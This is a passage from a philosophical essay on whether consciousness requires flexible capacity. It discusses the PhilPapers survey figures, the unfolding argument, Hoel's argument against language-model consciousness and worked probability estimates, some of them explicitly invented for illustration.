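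All 256 participants also had flexible capacity, so even if the results had fully supported workspace theory, they would not have shown whether a very small workspace is conscious. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. This would widen the range of brains tested, but mice and monkeys are also flexible, and they cannot describe what they see.

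### What philosophers already believe

Since no theory of consciousness is widely accepted, people's opinions about which beings are conscious depend heavily on their general judgment. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers which groups have at least some conscious members. These are the rough percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

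| Group | Some members are conscious |
|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% |
| Cats | 89% |
| Newborn babies | 84% |
| Fish | 65% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| Plants | 7% |
| Particles | 2% |

The figure for adult humans is a reason for some caution, because it is unlikely that one philosopher in twenty really doubts that adult humans are conscious. Some respondents probably skipped an option or objected to the question.

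The more flexibility the capacity claim requires for consciousness, the more of these philosophers reject it. If newborns aren't flexible enough, most philosophers already believe in exceptions. If newborns and flies are flexible enough but worms aren't, about a quarter believe in exceptions. If even worms are flexible enough, only the small minority who believe in conscious plants or particles clearly reject the claim.

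If the survey's figure for worms rose to 80% over the next fifty years because philosophers had become more sympathetic to small animals, that would not be a scientific discovery. A change of opinion counts as a discovery only if it is based on evidence that would have come out differently if worms felt nothing.

### The problem of confirmation

Scientists check theories of consciousness against what people report. Albantakis points out that there is no comparable check for a very simple system, even if it meets all of a theory's conditions.

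Consciousness would be hardest to confirm in a being that can't do anything complex, varied or new. Giving a report is itself a flexible act, because the speaker has to understand the question and find words for an experience she may never have described before. A being that could give a convincing report would therefore not be an exception to the capacity claim.

One way to confirm such a case is to wait until the subject can describe it. Suppose a woman is so heavily sedated that for ten minutes she can't follow an instruction, form a plan or do anything except flinch. The next day she describes a dull ache in her left hand and a humming noise. During those ten minutes, and at no other time, a clamp was pressing on that hand and a pump was running. Her report would be good evidence that she had experiences while unable to do any flexible task. The matching details would make it unlikely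 that she had invented the experiences later, though her brain might have stored the information unconsciously and produced the experience only when she remembered it.

Even if researchers could exclude that possibility, a defender could say that the woman, like dreamers, had flexible capacity all along and was temporarily unable to use it. The method also works only for beings that later recover, which excludes worms and logic gates.

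Another way is to extend the tests gradually. Researchers could start with several signs of consciousness in healthy adults, such as the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, and check that the signs agree. They could then look for these signs in patients, infants, other mammals, fish and finally worms. If the signs kept agreeing at each stage, that would be some reason to think they measured the same thing. Chandaria and colleagues describe proposals of this kind, which treat consciousness as a natural kind whose nature researchers gradually discover.

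Chandaria and colleagues also explain how signs of consciousness found in people can mislead us about a new group. A sign may not apply to the group at all, so its absence isn't evidence against consciousness. A snake would fail a hearing test that required raising a hand, whether or not it could hear. Or the sign may apply but have another explanation, as when a language model talks about its feelings because it has learned from human writing. Even a sign that works in the new group may be weaker evidence there than in people.

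These doubts accumulate, so a conclusion can be unreliable even if each step towards it is fairly safe. As an invented example, suppose there are five stages between healthy adults and worms, and tests that are trustworthy at one stage have an 80% chance of being trustworthy at the next. The chance that they are still trustworthy for worms is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### The unfolding argument

Confirmation may be even harder if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal structure. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and his colleagues argued that causal structure theories of consciousness are either false or unscientific. Their "unfolding argument" relies on the fact that a network with feedback can be converted into one without it.

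Suppose two boxes each have a button and a lamp. On each of three turns, you either press the button or leave it alone, and at the end the lamp comes on if you pressed an odd number of times. The first box has a single unit that feeds its state back into itself and flips whenever you press. The second box has three units in a row. The first unit records whether you pressed on the first turn and passes the result to the second unit, which flips it if you pressed on the second turn. The second unit then passes the result to the third, which flips it if you pressed on the third turn. The lamp behaves identically in both boxes, but signals in the second box travel only forwards. Like the one-way chain of lamps, the second box has a Φ of zero, so IIT implies that it isn't conscious.

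Doerig and his colleagues argue roughly as follows.

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness using what people report or do.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment based on reports or behaviour can tell the two apart.
4. Scientists can't use the difference inside the networks to decide which one is conscious, because whether that difference matters is what they are trying to find out.
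5. So a theory that makes consciousness depend on feedback is false if the unfolded network is conscious, and untestable if it isn't.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) similarly argues that researchers can't directly test a theory of consciousness by observing behaviour if the process that is supposed to produce consciousness isn't associated with any particular behaviour.

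Critics raise what seems a strong objection, that the unfolding argument would rule out too many theories. Suppose someone replaced a person's brain with an enormous table that listed a suitable response to every possible situation. Block imagined a machine like this to show that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent. The table would produce the same outputs as the person but has no workspace, so the unfolding argument seems to imply that workspace theory is also false or untestable. The only theories left would be those on which consciousness consists in behaviour, and Doerig and his colleagues say they aren't behaviourists.

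Some critics also reject the restriction to behaviour. They think scientists should develop theories using everything they know about human beings, including their own experience and what happens in the brain, and leave aside for now imaginary systems that are very unlike us, such as an unfolded person. If IIT kept making surprising and correct predictions about human experience, it would be odd to reject it because a different kind of network could produce the same reports.

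But this reply also makes it harder to confirm that a simple system is conscious. If it is too early to apply a theory to unfolded networks because they are so unlike people, it is also too early to apply it to a pair of lamps. The reply protects IIT as a theory of human beings by setting aside the cases that would refute the capacity claim.

The unfolding argument doesn't show that the lamps are unconscious either. At most it shows that no experiment based on behaviour could tell us.

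### Hoel's argument from testability

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) develops the unfolding argument into a general condition that theories of consciousness must meet. He assumes that a true, testable theory exists and asks what it would have to be like.

To test a theory of consciousness, scientists compare what it implies about a being's experience, given what is happening inside the being, with what they infer from the being's reports or behavior. According to Hoel, a theory can fail in two ways.

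A theory of consciousness fails if its answers are completely independent of the evidence from behaviour. Scientists could then replace a being's insides while keeping its behaviour the same. The theory would give a new answer after each replacement while the evidence stayed the same, so nearly all its answers would conflict with the evidence. Hoel thinks this happens to integrated information theory (IIT) and most functional theories, since one program can replace another that produces the same results.

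A theory also fails if the two things can never differ. If someone says that being conscious just *is* behaving as if one were conscious, no experiment could count against that theory, and it tells us nothing new. Hoel calls such theories trivial.

He then argues that a theory based on continual learning can avoid both problems. Suppose a dog burns its nose on a stove and keeps away from it afterwards. A fixed table of responses would treat the stove the same way both times, so it couldn't replace the dog in an experiment that tested for learning. The theory isn't trivial either. An animal can learn something without showing it until later, so the theory's implications can differ from what the behaviour suggests.

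Current language models don't learn in this way after training, because they receive the whole conversation again each time they reply. Hoel concludes that they aren't conscious, and that if consciousness depends on learning, a being must be learning the whole time it is conscious.

If Hoel is right, some of the simplest candidates, such as two lamps that swap states forever, have no experiences because they learn nothing. But his condition is easy to meet. He counts a system as static only if earlier inputs can never change how it responds to a given input. A snail that withdraws a little less each time you tap its shell isn't static. Neither is the imaginary shellfish with ten neurons, because one touch makes it briefly more sensitive to the next. So Hoel's argument doesn't support the view that a conscious being must be able to do anything complex, or anything new beyond a slight adjustment.

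It is also doubtful that learning avoids the problem. Someone could add a recorder to the table of responses, so that the machine chose each response by looking up its whole history. The machine would then avoid the stove, as the dog does. If keeping a record counts as learning, a very simple device can learn. If it doesn't, the machine and the dog behave alike and differ only inside, which is the difficulty Hoel started with. Hoel says that a table isn't a fair replacement if it needs the history as an extra input, but this machine records its own history. He admits that he hasn't ruled out every replacement for a learning system, and that other properties might avoid the problem too.

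Hoel's argument assumes that the true theory of consciousness is testable, which is its most important weakness for this question. He acknowledges the assumption and says that without it, he could conclude only that no informative, testable theory could count language models as conscious. That conclusion is much weaker because something can be true even if no test could reveal it. If someone tosses a coin in a locked room and melts it down before anyone looks, it still landed heads or tails, although nobody will ever know which. Similarly, there could be simple beings with experiences that no experiment could detect.

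Hoel thinks that if a theory implies that a very simple system is more conscious than a human, this could count as evidence against the theory, but only for someone who already takes simple behaviour as a sign that a system isn't highly conscious. He asks researchers to state such assumptions openly. Aaronson's objection to IIT seems to depend on such an assumption.

### Combining the theories

Someone who doesn't know which theory is right can still estimate how likely it is that a particular being is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues built a model to do this. It divides the theories into five groups, according to whether consciousness depends on behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the way an organism maintains itself, or its engagement with its surroundings. Let wᵢ be your confidence that group i is right, and pᵢ the probability that the being has what that group requires.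 Then

probability that it is conscious = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅.

The model estimates each pᵢ from 37 indicators, such as having a model of oneself or regulating the state of one's body. Evidence about one group also affects the estimates for the others. If an animal clearly has the bodily organisation that one group requires, the model treats the animal as probably having the right causal structure and computation too.

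If you have equal confidence in all five groups, a healthy adult scores 1.000, a fly 0.913 and a thermostat 0.000. The fly scores high because it has all the indicators for maintaining itself and most of those for engaging with its surroundings. The thermostat has at most two of the 37 indicators. The fly's score falls to 0.841 if you put most of your confidence in behaviour and computation, and rises to 0.976 if you put most of it in the last two groups.

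Chandaria and colleagues describe the inputs for these examples as fabricated and chose them to show how the model works, so the resulting numbers are not findings about flies. The model is useful because it helps two people who give a fly different scores find out whether they disagree about what consciousness requires or about what flies are like.

The model is biased against very simple systems, however, because its indicators describe the kind of organisation that people and animals have. The seven indicators for causal structure include a world model, a self-model and a way of monitoring one's own processing. A pair of lamps that copy each other would have at most two of them, so the lamps would presumably score low even if the person using the model were sure that consciousness depends on causal structure. Yet IIT, the best-known theory of that kind, implies that the lamps are conscious.

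### A worked example

The same kind of calculation can be used to estimate how likely it is that there are *any* conscious beings that can't do complex, varied or new tasks. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that you are 60% confident in theories that tie consciousness to some capacity for flexible control, 30% confident in structural theories like IIT, and 10% confident in something else, including theories nobody has thought of yet.

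Next, estimate how likely it is that such beings exist if each kind of theory is right. For the capacity-based theories you might say 5%, because a few damaged or very small systems might still have enough of the relevant process. For the structural theories you might say 80%, since simple systems with the right structure should be common. For the rest you have no idea, so you say 50%. Then

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.32.

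So there is about a one-in-three chance that such beings exist. To be discovered they must also be confirmed. If they exist, suppose the chance that science will ever confirm it is 30%, close to the result for the five stages between adults and worms. The chance of a discovery is then

0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096, or about 10%.

The table shows what happens if you change one of these inputs and keep the others the same.

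| Change | Such beings exist | Science confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32% | 10% |
| Chance on capacity-based theories rises from 5% to 40% | 53% | 16% |
| Chance on structural theories falls from 80% to 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Chance of confirmation rises from 30% to 60% | 32% | 19% |
| Chance of confirmation falls from 30% to 5% | 32% | 2% |

You might make the first change if you accepted an undemanding version of workspace theory, on which an animal with a few neurons could be conscious. The capacity claim would then be more likely false than true, but the chance that science will confirm this would still be only 16%. Even if you were certain that such beings exist, the chance of a discovery couldn't exceed 30%, because that is the assumed chance of confirming that they exist, if they do.

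The chance of confirmation may also depend on which theory is right. Of the 32% in the original example, 24 percentage points come from structural theories and 8 from other theories. If the unfolding argument is right, claims based on structural theories are especially hard to confirm. If you reduce the chance of confirmation to 10% for structural theories and raise it to 60% for the others, the chance of a discovery is 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.6, or about 7%.

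Scientists could also think they have found such beings when none exist. If the chance of this mistake is 5% in that case, it adds 0.68 × 0.05, or about 3 percentage points, to the original 10%. An apparent discovery would then have about a one in four chance of being wrong.

Finally, suppose that science reaches its end without confirming a single case, and makes no mistakes of this kind. The probability that such beings exist would then be

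(0.32 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.096) = 0.224 / 0.904, or about 25%.

Failing to find them would therefore only lower the probability that the capacity claim is false from 32% to 25%. In this example, someone could correctly predict that science would never recognise such a being, and the capacity claim would still have a one-in-four chance of being false.
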